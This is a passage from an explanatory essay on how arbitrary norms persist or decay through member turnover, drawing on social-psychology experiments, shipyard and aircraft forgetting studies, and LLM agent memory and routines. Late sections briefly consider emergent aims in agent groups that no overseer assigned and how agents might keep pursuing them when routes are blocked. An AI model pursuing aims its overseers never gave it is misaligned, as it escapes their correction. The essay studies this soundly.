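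The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had goals. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) gives a reason to expect this to work for organizations and other artificial systems, which are as they are only because goals or purposes mould them to their environment. But he also noted that such systems could have been quite different in other circumstances, which makes it hard to make empirical claims about them. An observer can nearly always find some goal that fits what a group has already done, so the goal-based prediction has to come before the event. It also has to be more accurate than the rule-based prediction across several kinds of failure. Even then, the result would not show whether the group really has a goal or only behaves as if it had one.

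A defender of the deflationary reading could also reply that training had given each agent in the shop a general tendency to fix whatever looked broken. If so, the agents would have dealt with the foreign cards without the four rules, and the model's weights carried the aim.

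## Do arbitrary norms survive when every group member is replaced?

Social psychologists have studied how habits pass to new members by planting one in a small group, replacing the members one at a time and recording how long the habit lasts. The method works only if newcomers would not have developed the habit on their own. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether newcomers learned it from the group or brought it with them, which was the problem with the agents in the online shop.

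Experimenters can use a visual illusion to create an arbitrary norm. A still point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people estimating how far it moves rely heavily on one another because they have nothing to measure. In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif arranged for accomplices to call out exaggerated distances, and most of the real participants gave similar ones. Without accomplices, a group still settles on a shared range of estimates. This range is its natural norm, meaning the one it forms under present conditions when no older members teach it anything. A taught norm is more arbitrary the further it lies from the natural one.

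### A false norm and its afterlife

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the illusion to test whether a false norm could outlive the people who introduced it. In the condition with the most accomplices, three of them sat with one ordinary participant and gave estimates of 15 to 16 inches, compared with a natural norm of about 4 inches. After each round, one accomplice left and a new participant joined, so the fourth generation contained no accomplices. Newcomers then replaced the earlier participants in the same way.

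Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) report in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* that significant traces of the planted norm remained for about four or five generations after the last accomplice had gone. By then, participants were learning the exaggeration from people who did not know that anyone had invented it. Estimates then tended to return to the level of the control groups.

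Jacobs and Campbell had expected that their strongest conditions might produce a norm that persisted undiminished. But MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, report that the number of accomplices had little clear effect. Jacobs and Campbell explained the norm's decline by proposing that each newcomer's estimates fell slightly closer to the natural norm than those of the people they learned from. They called this process "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction" (quoted in Caldwell and Eve, 2014, *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*).

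### A moderate norm and an extreme one

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had been too implausible to last, because ordinary estimates spread over about 7 inches and the accomplices had kept theirs within one inch. In their own experiment, the accomplices' estimates had a normal spread, and the planted norms were set at two distances from the natural one. Accomplices gave estimates of 9 to 15 inches, centred on 12, in the moderate condition and 15 to 21 inches, centred on 18, in the extreme condition. A third set of groups had no accomplices.

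The participants were male high-school students who heard that the military and space programmes needed to know how accurately people judge distance. In each generation, four people each made 30 estimates aloud. The accomplices left one at a time, and the groups then continued for eight more generations. The table gives mean estimates in inches and the share of estimates that fell inside the planted range. For the groups without accomplices, the generation count starts at their first generation.

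| Generation without accomplices | Natural: mean | Moderate: mean | Moderate: in range | Extreme: mean | Extreme: in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 10.6 | 83% | 13.1 | 28% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 74% | 10.6 | 18% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 65% | 7.6 | 2% |
| 6 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 37% | 7.0 | 1% |
| 7 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 37% | 7.1 | 1% |
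| 8 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

A group still had a direct link to the accomplices after the last one left, because three of the four people in the next generation had heard an accomplice speak. If the longest-serving member always left, the fourth generation was the first in which nobody had. In that generation, the moderate groups still put 72% of their estimates in the planted range, compared with 5% in the extreme groups. From the seventh generation on, nobody had even sat with anyone who had heard an accomplice, and the moderate groups put 37% of their estimates in the range.

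Each condition had only two groups, so the figures for any single generation are rough. By the eighth generation, the differences between the three conditions were no longer statistically significant. The experiment also leaves open whether Jacobs and Campbell's norm collapsed because its spread was narrow. MacNeil and Sherif made both of their planted norms equally wide, and they had doubled the distance between the participants and the light, which affects how far the light seems to move.

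### How quickly the difference shrinks

Jacobs and Campbell's explanation can be put into a formula. Suppose each generation's estimate is a weighted average of the previous generation's estimate $x_g$ and the natural norm $n$:

$$x_{g+1} = r\,x_g + (1-r)\,n$$

Subtracting $n$ from both sides shows that each generation keeps a fraction $r$ of the deviation it inherits. After $g$ generations,

$$x_g - n = r^g\,(x_0 - n)$$

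Jacobs and Campbell's accomplices gave estimates about 11.5 inches above the natural norm. If $r = 0.7$, a value chosen only for illustration, the group's deviation from that norm would be 8.1 inches after one generation, 3.9 after three and 1.9 after five. After ten it would be 0.3, too small to notice in estimates that people give to the nearest inch. A higher starting point would delay the return to $n$ but not change where the group ends up.

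MacNeil and Sherif's means allow a rough estimate of $r$. The groups without accomplices averaged 4.75 inches over their eight generations. Measured from that average, the extreme groups' deviation fell from about 11.2 inches to 1.8 in seven steps, which gives an $r$ of about 0.77. The moderate groups' deviation fell from 6.5 inches to 2.6, which gives about 0.88. Each step replaces one member in four, so a full turnover takes four steps and would leave roughly 35% of the extreme deviation and 60% of the moderate one.

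A constant $r$ doesn't fit either condition well. Over the first three steps, the extreme groups kept about 68% of their deviation per generation and the moderate groups kept about 93%. After the fourth generation, both kept about 84%. Newcomers may discount a norm heavily when it is far from what they see, and discount it less once it has become believable. With only two groups per condition, this explanation is tentative.

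### Easy rules, hard rules and advice

A norm can be arbitrary without being worse than the alternatives. Karl Weick and David Gilfillan separated being arbitrary from being worse in 1971 with a number game, which MacNeil and Sherif describe. Three players who could not communicate each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work, such as two players always choosing 5 and the third making up the difference. The experimenters assigned each group an easy or a difficult procedure and replaced one player per generation for 11 generations.

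Groups with a difficult procedure had changed to an easier one by the fourth generation, while those with an easy procedure kept it throughout, although several others were just as easy. When procedures are equally good, the formula has no single $n$ to draw newcomers away from the current one, and a player who switches alone will spoil the total.

The difficult procedures disappeared even though the experimenters had told every newcomer which procedure the group used, and that official instruction was still in force. The groups kept trying to hit the target but changed how they did it, as a group with an aim would. However, they had not inherited this aim from earlier players, because it was the object of the game.

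How newcomers understand the setting also matters. The sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the still-light experiment in 1977 with instructions that emphasized membership of an institution or organization. Mesoudi and Whiten report that these groups passed on the arbitrary norm significantly more faithfully. Zucker (1987) describes an institutionalized pattern as rule-like and embedded in formal structures that don't depend on particular people or situations. A participant who thinks an estimate belongs to the organization has less reason to treat it as one person's mistake. The light and the room were the same, so $r$ can't depend only on how far a norm is from the natural one.

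Uncertainty about results can also help a norm persist. Caldwell and Eve had people in chains of five build towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay. Each person saw photographs of two earlier towers but never met the builders. The first photographs showed towers the experimenters had built to either a square or a three-legged design. All the builders earned more for a taller tower, but some were also told, falsely, that it would have to survive structural tests before it was measured.

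The third, fourth and fifth builders in each chain had not seen the original photographs. Those who expected tests still copied the original design significantly more than chance. Those who expected none did not, because earlier builders had felt free to experiment. Copying hurt performance, since towers in the chains that began with the square design were shorter on average. The design was passed on through pictures alone, without conversation or any pressure to conform in front of others.

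Advice from predecessors can sustain a convention when a record of their behaviour does not. Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher had successive pairs play a game in which both players earned money only if they chose the same option, but each earned more from a different option. Mesoudi and Whiten report that when players received advice from their predecessors, with reasons, they formed conventions that lasted for long periods and then changed abruptly. When players saw only a history of earlier choices and payments, behaviour kept fluctuating. A player who sees only the history still has to guess how the current partner will interpret it.

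### Traditions that groups made themselves

*Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004) studied groups without accomplices. Four students at a time chose by consensus between solving word puzzles on red cards and on blue cards. A red puzzle paid each of them 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but was followed by a time-out of one, two or three minutes. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced one member, for 10 to 15 generations.

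A puzzle took about a minute, so red paid roughly 10 cents a minute. Blue paid about 6 cents a minute with a three-minute time-out, 8 with a two-minute one and 12.5 with a one-minute one. With three-minute time-outs, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With two-minute time-outs, most groups leaned towards red, but less consistently. With one-minute time-outs, the groups showed a weak preference for blue. Solving times varied so much that members found the smaller differences in pay hard to notice.

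Observers counted what members told newcomers. Teaching began at once and continued at a steady rate, probably because the group could not go on earning until the newcomer agreed. Accurate explanations were about eight times as common as false ones, such as an exaggerated length for the time-out. Orders without an explanation, such as "Just choose red", were rarer still. In the conditions with longer time-outs, 10% of what members told newcomers was false, compared with 4% in the condition with the shortest time-out. Baum and colleagues suggest that exaggeration may have made newcomers agree sooner, though they did not record whether newcomers resisted.

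Baum and colleagues separated tradition from fresh discovery by looking at groups that chose one colour almost every time and counting the members who had never experienced the other. By this measure, traditions grew over about five generations and then held steady. Some groups would choose the other colour once to show a newcomer what happened, which also let them notice if the payments had changed.

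In two pilot sessions with two-minute time-outs, groups got stuck on blue, the worse choice. The experimenter eventually made them choose red several times, but they usually failed to notice that no time-out followed and went straight back to blue. A mistaken tradition can therefore persist even when members are earning money and could discover the error with a watch. Mesoudi and Whiten caution that the replacement studies in which performance improved never compared a chain with one person who worked at the task for as long as the whole chain did.

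### Do a language model's defaults act as a natural norm?

In the formula, where a chain ends up depends on what newcomers would do by themselves. People's prior knowledge similarly shapes the text they pass on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had participants read a story, recall it and pass their version to the next person. The stories became shorter, and English participants retelling Native American tales dropped or replaced supernatural events that made no sense to them. Later experiments found that chains drift towards gender stereotypes and other expectations people already hold.

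*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution (2026)* looks for the same drift in language models. Model collapse is the loss of variety that can occur when models learn from earlier models' text. Over ten generations, five runs with different random seeds became more alike, and a measure of the difference between their outputs fell from 0.042 to 0.019 (zero means identical distributions). All five ended with regular word forms, mostly subject-verb-object sentences and fewer kinds of construction. The paper interprets this end state as the model's prior, its expectations about language before it sees any particular text.

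A default can be one of several influences on a text. Rare constructions can also drop out by chance rather than preference, and runs that start close together may finish close together. Filtering the text for quality slowed the convergence, as the theory predicts when a chain has to remain useful for communication.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models (2026)* studies sentences that a model repeatedly paraphrases or translates, taking each output as the next input. Its simulations and mathematical analysis show that the text can either keep diverging or fall into a cycle. A formula with a single $n$ describes neither case. Similarly, an instruction that successive agents rewrite might settle into a few recurring wordings, or it might never settle.

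Groups of models can also agree on a choice that no default dictates. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations (2024)*, agents chose names from a list until the whole population used the same one. Several names were almost equally popular at first, then one quickly took over. All but the least advanced model reached a shared convention by round 15, and the result held for populations of up to 200 agents and lists of up to 26 names. Once everybody uses a name, a newcomer who wants to match the others should adopt it, as in the easy version of the number game. However, these results concern how a convention forms, which is a separate question from whether it survives turnover.

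Planted norms had mixed effects in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation (2025)*. The experimenters gave agents altruistic or selfish starting norms in their context, then let them vote on a community norm as they harvested resources. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o agents typically lasted about 30 rounds whichever norm they started with. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, especially after a selfish start. Some altruistic groups of smaller models harvested too little and starved.

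For the first two models, survival depended more on which model was used than on the planted norm. But survival time is an indirect measure of behaviour, since two groups can behave differently and last equally long. The paper describes behaviour as sticking to the initial norm because agents updated their views only through their context.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents (2026)*, which counts the lasting contacts agents form, gives more direct evidence that defaults differ. The reference agents averaged 3.2 partners and spent 58% of that contact on one of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash agents had 39 of a possible 49 partners, with only 5% of their contact going to the most frequent one. Llama 4 Scout agents had 2.6 partners. If groups running on one model naturally keep a few close partners and groups running on another talk to nearly everyone,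 the same planted rule could be moderate for the first and extreme for the second. Defaults do not depend on the model alone, since agents built from a different set of personas had 13 partners.

Agents can also behave alike without sharing a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough (2026)* argues that studies of language-model societies have largely failed to measure the expectations that distinguish a norm from other regular behaviour. These expectations include what members think others will do and what they think others ought to do. The agents in the compiler project, for example, could all fix the same bug without expecting anything of one another.

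To test planted norms properly, an experimenter would first run fresh instances of the same model on the same task to find the norm they follow by default. The planted norm would have to differ from that default, because otherwise its survival would not be evidence of inheritance. The experimenter would then replace every instance that had met the planted agents and measure how much of the difference remained. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction (2024)* tried a related design with simulated agents that infer rules from what they observe, rather than with language models. Norms lasted across generations under some conditions, and were more likely to last when newcomers had more chances to learn from agents who practised them.

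### Stakes, records and interests

Very little depended on an estimate in the dark room. MacNeil and Sherif point out that political and religious attitudes, which people care about much more, may persist for generations even when they no longer suit the conditions. They also describe the United States Army custom, before the Second World War, of addressing an officer in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Old soldiers taught this to wartime recruits with some success at first, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still did it. The recruits were numerous, were not professional soldiers and could hope to become officers themselves.

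English spelling has been far more durable. MacNeil and Sherif trace much of its awkwardness to Norman-French scribes, who wrote English sounds with French conventions. People who spell by ear still produce quite different forms, so something like a natural norm exists, but each generation keeps seeing the inherited spelling in dictionaries and printed books. The participants in the dark room had no such record and heard only the latest estimates.

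A small change to the formula shows why this matters. Let $d_g$ be the deviation from the natural norm after $g$ generations. Suppose newcomers give weight $a$ to current members and weight $b$ to a record of the original norm:

$$d_{g+1} = a\,d_g + b\,d_0$$

The deviation now settles at $b/(1-a)$ times its original size instead of shrinking to zero. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.1$, newcomers give the past the same total weight as in the earlier example with $r = 0.7$, but a quarter of the deviation, about 2.9 of the original 11.5 inches, remains indefinitely. If they ignore current members and give the record the full 0.7, the deviation stays at 8.1 inches. This result depends on the record staying unchanged and on newcomers continuing to give it weight. In the number game, players with difficult procedures did not give the record weight for long.

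Most of these experiments also gave nobody a reason to defend a particular norm, such as an estimate of how far a light had moved. In 1983, Chester Insko and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a real organization, in which groups made and traded paper models while newcomers replaced existing members. In one condition, a group could seize the others' goods. Mesoudi and Whiten report that the seizures led to strikes, slowdowns and sabotage, and that groups which traded voluntarily produced and earned more. The voluntary traders also developed a rule that put the longest-serving member in charge. Newcomers had a reason to keep this rule because they could expect to take charge themselves later.

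## How fast do organizations and agents forget?

The earlier calculation about written rules assumed that people who know a rule never forget it and that the record never goes out of date. Organizations do forget, and economists have tried to measure how quickly. Knowledge depreciation is the rate at which an organization's past learning stops affecting its performance.

### How economists measure forgetting

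Nobody can observe a firm's knowledge directly, so researchers infer it from production records. They assume that each unit of output adds one unit of knowledge, and that a fixed share of the existing stock survives each month:

$$K_t = \lambda K_{t-1} + q_t$$

Here $K_t$ is the stock of knowledge in month $t$, $q_t$ is that month's output, and $\lambda$ is the share of knowledge that survives from one month to the next. If $\lambda$ is 1, the firm forgets nothing. If $\lambda$ is 0.75 and production stops, 75% of the stock remains after one month, 56% after two, and about 3% ($0.75^{12}$) after a year.

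A second equation connects knowledge with $L_t$, the hours of labour that one unit takes:

$$L_t = A K_t^{-b}$$

$A$ is a constant, $b$ measures how much experience helps, and $K$ measures knowledge by counting past output, with more weight on recent work. T. P. Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production led engineers to expect labour per plane to fall by 20% whenever total past output doubled, which corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.32. With this value, a shipyard whose $K$ has fallen by 97% can still build ships, but it needs about three times as many hours for the next one. The fall in $K$ doesn't mean that its workers have forgotten 97% of what they knew.

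Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by finding the value that makes the two equations best fit the recorded hours. They need a firm whose output rose and fell, because data from steady production might fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting just as well as a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting (Benkard, 2000, *Learning and Forgetting*).

The first equation also implies a limit on how much a firm can know, however long it has been in business. At a constant monthly output $q$, the stock settles at $q/(1-\lambda)$, which is four months' output if $\lambda$ is 0.75 and 25 months' output if it is 0.96.

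### Ships, pizzas and aircraft

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced the depreciation equation in a 1990 study of the American yards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would keep between 3% and 14% of its knowledge after a year.

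Service firms seem to forget quickly too. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The cost of each pizza fell as the stores gained experience, but this knowledge depreciated rapidly.

Benkard studied the L-1011, a passenger jet. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. Hours per plane fell to about a sixth of their starting level by the 112th plane, and then rose. An ordinary learning curve can't explain the rise, because it depends on total past output, which never falls. When Benkard let knowledge depreciate, the model's squared errors fell from 12.9 to 2.9. His preferred estimate of $\lambda$ was 0.96 a month, much higher than the ship and pizza estimates. At that rate, 61% of knowledge remains after a year. With his learning rates of 35%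 to 40% per doubling of experience, a year without production would add roughly 36% to 43% to the hours needed for the next plane.

### Why the estimates disagree

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, reexamined the case using records from the National Archives. He found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier estimates, and concluded that the rates "may well be zero". His data let him control for changes in the mix of products, which matters because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship will need more hours to build it, and an analysis that treats all ships alike can count those extra hours as forgetting.

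*The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes Hidalgo as saying that Thompson's rate of forgetting was 3% to 6% a month and that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. It would lose half that quickly only at the 6% rate.

| Study | Product | Monthly $\lambda$ | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 0.75 to 0.85 | 3% to 14% |
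| Thompson | Liberty ships | 0.94 to 0.97, possibly 1 | 48% to 69%, possibly all |
| Benkard | L-1011 aircraft | 0.96 | 61% |

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) had already questioned the size of the learning effect. It showed that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest yards, equipment per worker also rose and quality fell. Thompson measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. If past output is partly a proxy for new cranes and hastier welding, $\lambda$ doesn't measure memory alone.

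Economists have had a similar dispute about the L-1011. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to the analysis. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may ask for parts from planes still on the production line. With these variables included, forgetting played a much smaller role. Costs also rose only slightly around strikes at Lockheed and its rival McDonnell Douglas, and soon returned to normal. Managers took over production-line jobs during strikes, so the firm kept practising without its usual workers.

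Benkard had rejected the 1977 strike as an explanation because it came when output was already low, and hours per plane reached their second peak more than two years after it ended. Kleiner and his colleagues had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. The dispute over the aircraft is therefore still open. For the ships, estimates range from a loss of 25% a month to no loss.

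### What speeds forgetting and what slows it

Interruptions matter because workers get out of practice and some leave the firm. Benkard describes how Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell and often could not get the same ones back when orders recovered. A union agreement made the disruption worse by letting workers with seniority move up into vacant jobs and displace junior colleagues during layoffs. Each move led to another, so a single opening could cause as many as ten job changes. A firm can therefore lose skill even if most of its workers stay and nobody forgets anything.

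The evidence on turnover is mixed. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that hiring and firing did not contribute significantly to forgetting in the shipyards. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) used data on ambulance companies and their staff to separate turnover from skill loss among people who stay, and found that sizable skill loss was a cause of forgetting.

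Forgetting also depends on the kind of task. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study of interruptions, found that forgetting depended on how much people had learned and how long they had been away. It was considerable for procedural tasks, which involve a sequence of separate steps, but may be negligible for tasks of continuous control, such as steering. Cohen and Bacdayan use "procedural" in a different sense when they claim that procedural memory decays slowly. The usual example of procedural memory is riding a bicycle, which is mostly continuous control, so the two claims need not conflict.

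Building knowledge into tools can slow its loss. Hidalgo argues that knowledge decays faster in people than in technology, though technology can't adapt to a new problem by itself. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* retells his example of Moses Brown, who bought a cotton-spinning machine in New England that nobody there could run properly. Brown had to wait until Samuel Slater, who had worked with such machines in England, arrived and repaired it.

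When a factory adds a second shift, the new workers' progress can show how much of its knowledge is in its equipment and procedures and how much is in its people. Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996) studied such a factory in *An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer*. The new workers use the same machines and procedures as the first shift but have less practice. If they quickly become as productive, much of the knowledge must be in the equipment and procedures. If they have to repeat the first shift's slow improvement, it is mostly in the people.

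Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011 in 1978, which let Benkard measure a related kind of transfer. The same plants built both versions, but only about 70% of the production tasks overlapped. Benkard also reports that aircraft executives avoid changing a production process, even to improve it, because changes disrupt workers' routines.

Practice can preserve a skill that an organization seldom needs. Builders at the Ise Shrine in Japan replace the main buildings every 20 years, partly to pass their techniques on to the next generation.

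### Accidental and deliberate forgetting

None of these estimates separates knowledge a firm wanted to keep from knowledge it was glad to lose. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, studied forgetting in international business alliances. A companion article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, distinguishes accidental forgetting, which usually destroys something valuable, from intentional forgetting, which can help. A company may need to discard old knowledge that keeps it from changing or bad habits picked up from a partner.

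Deliberate forgetting is one way out of Levitt and March's competency trap, in which a team sticks with a familiar method that is worse than a new one. But an organization can delete a rule in an afternoon, and its members may keep following it from habit. Members can also accidentally stop following a rule that is still in the manual.

The distinction is harder to apply to AI agents because the same deletion can be both deliberate and accidental. Suppose an engineer sets a memory store to delete every note more than 90 days old. The engineer chose this policy, but nobody decided that the agents should lose a warning about a task they do once a year.

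### How agents lose what they wrote down

An agent's context is limited, so a system that runs for weeks has to shorten its history. Some systems keep only the most recent exchanges. Others replace older exchanges with a summary, and later summarize the summary. Du uses the term "summarization drift" for the gradual loss of details that come up rarely, whether or not they are important.

Du gives the example of an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and compresses its history at least three times in a week. On the first day, somebody tells it never to call the production database directly. The instruction may survive the first summary but be gone by the third, because it doesn't come up again in later conversations. Du says that deployed chatbots and coding assistants have had similar problems, but his example is an illustration and includes no failure rate.

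If each new summary keeps a given line with probability $s$, the line survives $n$ summaries with probability $s^n$. For $s = 0.9$, that is 73% after three and 35% after ten. Depreciation in a shipyard has the same form, but it depends on the number of months instead of the number of rewrites. A line can also survive with a different meaning. "Never call the database directly" might become "be careful with the database", which allows direct calls.

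Keeping the full record in an external store avoids this loss, but the agent must then find the right entry. Many systems convert each entry into numbers that represent its meaning and retrieve the few entries most similar to the current request. Du gives the example of a user who asks, "Why did that crash?" The agent needs an error log from two sessions ago, but another entry may be more similar to the question. Du argues that as stores grow, the difficulty shifts from having enough space to retrieving the most useful entries.

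Deleting old or duplicate entries makes retrieval easier but can remove something an agent will need. Fixed rules, such as deletion by age, are predictable but ignore an entry's content. Developers can also train a model to decide what to store, summarize and discard. Du reports that such models learn strategies that are not obvious, such as summarizing before the context is full. What a model forgets then depends partly on what its training rewarded. If training rewarded only quick success on ordinary tasks, it would do little to make the model keep a warning about a rare disaster.

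A note can also go stale while its text stays intact. If a company moves a server, for example, a note giving the old address no longer helps. Du warns that recalling stale information can be worse than recalling nothing, since an agent without the note might have looked up the new address.

| What went wrong | Does the original text still exist? | What would put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| A summary left it out | Only if the system kept the full record | Going back to the full record |
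| Retrieval missed it | Yes | A better search |
| A clean-up deleted it | No, unless there is a backup | Restoring it or learning it again |
| It went out of date | Yes | Checking it against current conditions |

Most of the measurements Du reports, including the one on linked tasks, compare an agent with some form of memory to one without it. In a simulated town of 25 characters, removing the step in which characters reflected on their experiences made their behaviour repetitive within 48 simulated hours.

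Du also says that Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, progressed 15.3 times more slowly without its library of saved skills. This is weak evidence about the library, because elsewhere in the survey Du uses the same figure for Voyager's lead over earlier agents.

These comparisons suggest that memory matters a great deal for some tasks. They don't provide a $\lambda$ for agents, or show how much of a loss comes from summaries, failed searches, deletions or stale notes. To find out, an experimenter could plant a fact that later tasks require, run many sessions, and after each failure check whether the fact was still in the store, whether the agent had loaded it, and whether it was still true.

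### Why a complete archive can still forget

A store that never loses a word can still fail as a memory. For a note to change what an agent does, the store must contain it, the agent must load it, and the agent must act on it. The chance of all three is

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{loaded} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{loaded})$$

A memory that loses information can be more useful than one that keeps everything, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an archive keeps every note, but the agent finds the relevant one only 30% of the time and follows it in 80% of those cases. The note then affects what the agent does on 24% of the occasions when it should. Now suppose the agent always loads a short summary instead, and each rewrite of the summary has a 90% chance of keeping the note. If the agent still follows the note 80% of the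 time when it is there, the chance of an effect is 72% after one rewrite. The summary remains better for the first eleven rewrites, and after that the archive is better.

Loading a note doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Du cites research finding that models recall information less reliably from the middle of a long context than from the beginning or the end. Loading more notes to avoid missing one can therefore make each less effective.

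A note that no agent loads has no effect, but a different question, a better search tool or an agent that reads the whole folder can bring it back into use months later. An old shipyard has no similar way to recover the skills of workers who have left and died. So if a pattern of behaviour disappears from a group of agents, an investigator can't conclude that its source is gone until they have checked the stored notes.

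### Does losing a skill mean losing an aim?

The depreciation studies measured the hours needed to build a ship or a plane and the cost of a pizza, but none of them measured the organization's aims. Lockheed became slower at building the L-1011 after its 112th plane, but nothing suggests that it had forgotten its aim of building planes. It completed 138 more and ended production in the early 1980s, after losing several billion dollars on the aircraft.

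An aim may last longer than a skill because it can take far fewer words to record. Suppose a job depends on 20 separate lessons and each has a 95% chance of surviving for a year. The chance that all 20 survive is 36%, while a single line stating the job's purpose has a 95% chance. People also relearn a skill slowly through practice, whereas an agent can take up "keep this service running" the first time it reads it.

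A standing instruction in a file that every session loads can therefore keep its full effect for a thousand sessions and lose it as soon as somebody deletes the line, whereas a shipyard's knowledge fades. An instruction given once in conversation is more easily lost. Du's database rule is as short as any statement of an aim, but it disappears because nobody repeats it. Where an instruction is kept may therefore matter more than its length.

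Lockheed's case is weaker evidence about emergent aims. Employees could always tell from managers, customers and contracts that the company built aircraft, much as Carlini's prompt gave every new session the goal of a working compiler. An emergent aim has no such official source. If it exists only in a few notes and in the habits of current agents, cleaning up the store and ending those instances could remove it.

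Agents can also fail the blocked-route test because they have lost a skill, even if they still have the aim. If they have lost their notes on how the backup system works, they may try to restart a service, fail and give up. The results alone would look the same if they had never cared about the service, so the commands they tried would be better evidence.

This is less likely with AI agents than with shipyard workers, because an instance that starts without notes still has the general skills in its model's weights, such as how to search code and restart a program. It lacks only what was specific to the project. An aim that survives in one line of text may therefore reach an agent that can already pursue it.

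## How far does practice depart from the written procedure?

People may ignore a rule in the manual or follow one that was never written down. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, describes four years of fieldwork in the housing department of a large state university. She chose five annual routines, including hiring and residence hall move-in, to learn what kept routines stable, but found that most of them were changing substantially.

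Job applicants, for example, at first applied separately to every hall they wanted to work in and could receive several offers. Later they sent in one application, went through a central screening and received at most one offer. Staff still recognized this as hiring, because applications, screening, interviews and offers all remained. According to Feldman, people make such changes when the results of the previous round fall short of what they wanted or suggest something they had not thought of trying.

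### The routine, the performance and the document

In *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, Feldman and Pentland (2003) distinguish a routine as people understand it (the ostensive aspect) from the routine as particular people perform it on a particular occasion (the performative aspect). A document that describes the routine is an artifact, and they warn against mistaking it for either aspect.

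Suppose a company's manual requires a receipt for every expense. An employee loses a taxi receipt, and the accounts clerk pays the claim anyway because the sum is small. The employee mentions this to colleagues, who stop keeping receipts for taxis. A year later, the manual is unchanged, but everybody understands that small claims need no receipt, and new staff learn this from whoever sits next to them. Each payment was guided by the current understanding and also changed it a little. The clerk's reaction mattered as much as the employee's lapse, which fits the view of Geiger and Schroeder (2014) that routines change through the relation between following rules and breaking them.

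Grandinetti (2022), in *A Routine-Based Theory of Routine Replication*, finds a contradiction in this theory. Feldman and Pentland treat the ostensive aspect both as the abstract routine and as participants' differing understandings of it. If those understandings vary from person to person and performances vary from day to day, it is hard to see why anyone would recognize a repeated pattern. Grandinetti discusses one answer from Dionysiou and Tsoukas, who argue that people who keep working together develop at least a minimum of shared expectations. AI instances that never overlap can't do this, so any expectations they share must come from their training or from something they read.

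In *Designing routines* (2008), Pentland and Feldman use a failed software implementation to argue that managers cannot design a routine just by designing an artifact. Managers who expect a new system to produce a new pattern of work assume that the technology determines what people do. Pentland and Feldman suggest starting with the actions instead, by mapping their order and the part people and tools play in each.

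Grandinetti reports that they also distinguish two kinds of artifact. Rules and written procedures are meant to codify how people understand the routine, while work logs and databases are traces of what people did. A rule file is an artifact of the first kind, and a project's history of changes is one of the second.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. According to the GAO, an agency that investigates for the US Congress, the pilots had mistaken the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the accident partly to "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

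In Snook's account, planners write rules for a situation in which all the units have to act together. On most days the units hardly affect one another, so each adapts the rules to its own work and nothing goes wrong. But each still assumes that the others are following the rules as written. This becomes dangerous when the units suddenly have to act together again.

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes how controllers in an AWACS, a radar aircraft, departed from procedure. One controller handled aircraft on the way to the zone and was supposed to hand each one over at the boundary to a second controller, who handled those inside. Helicopters usually went only a few miles in and stayed briefly, so the first controller kept them. Leveson and colleagues think crews probably adopted this habit to avoid two handovers on every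 trip.

That day the helicopters flew on towards Irbil, deep inside the zone. The controller responsible for the zone didn't know about them, and the one who did thought they were near the boundary.

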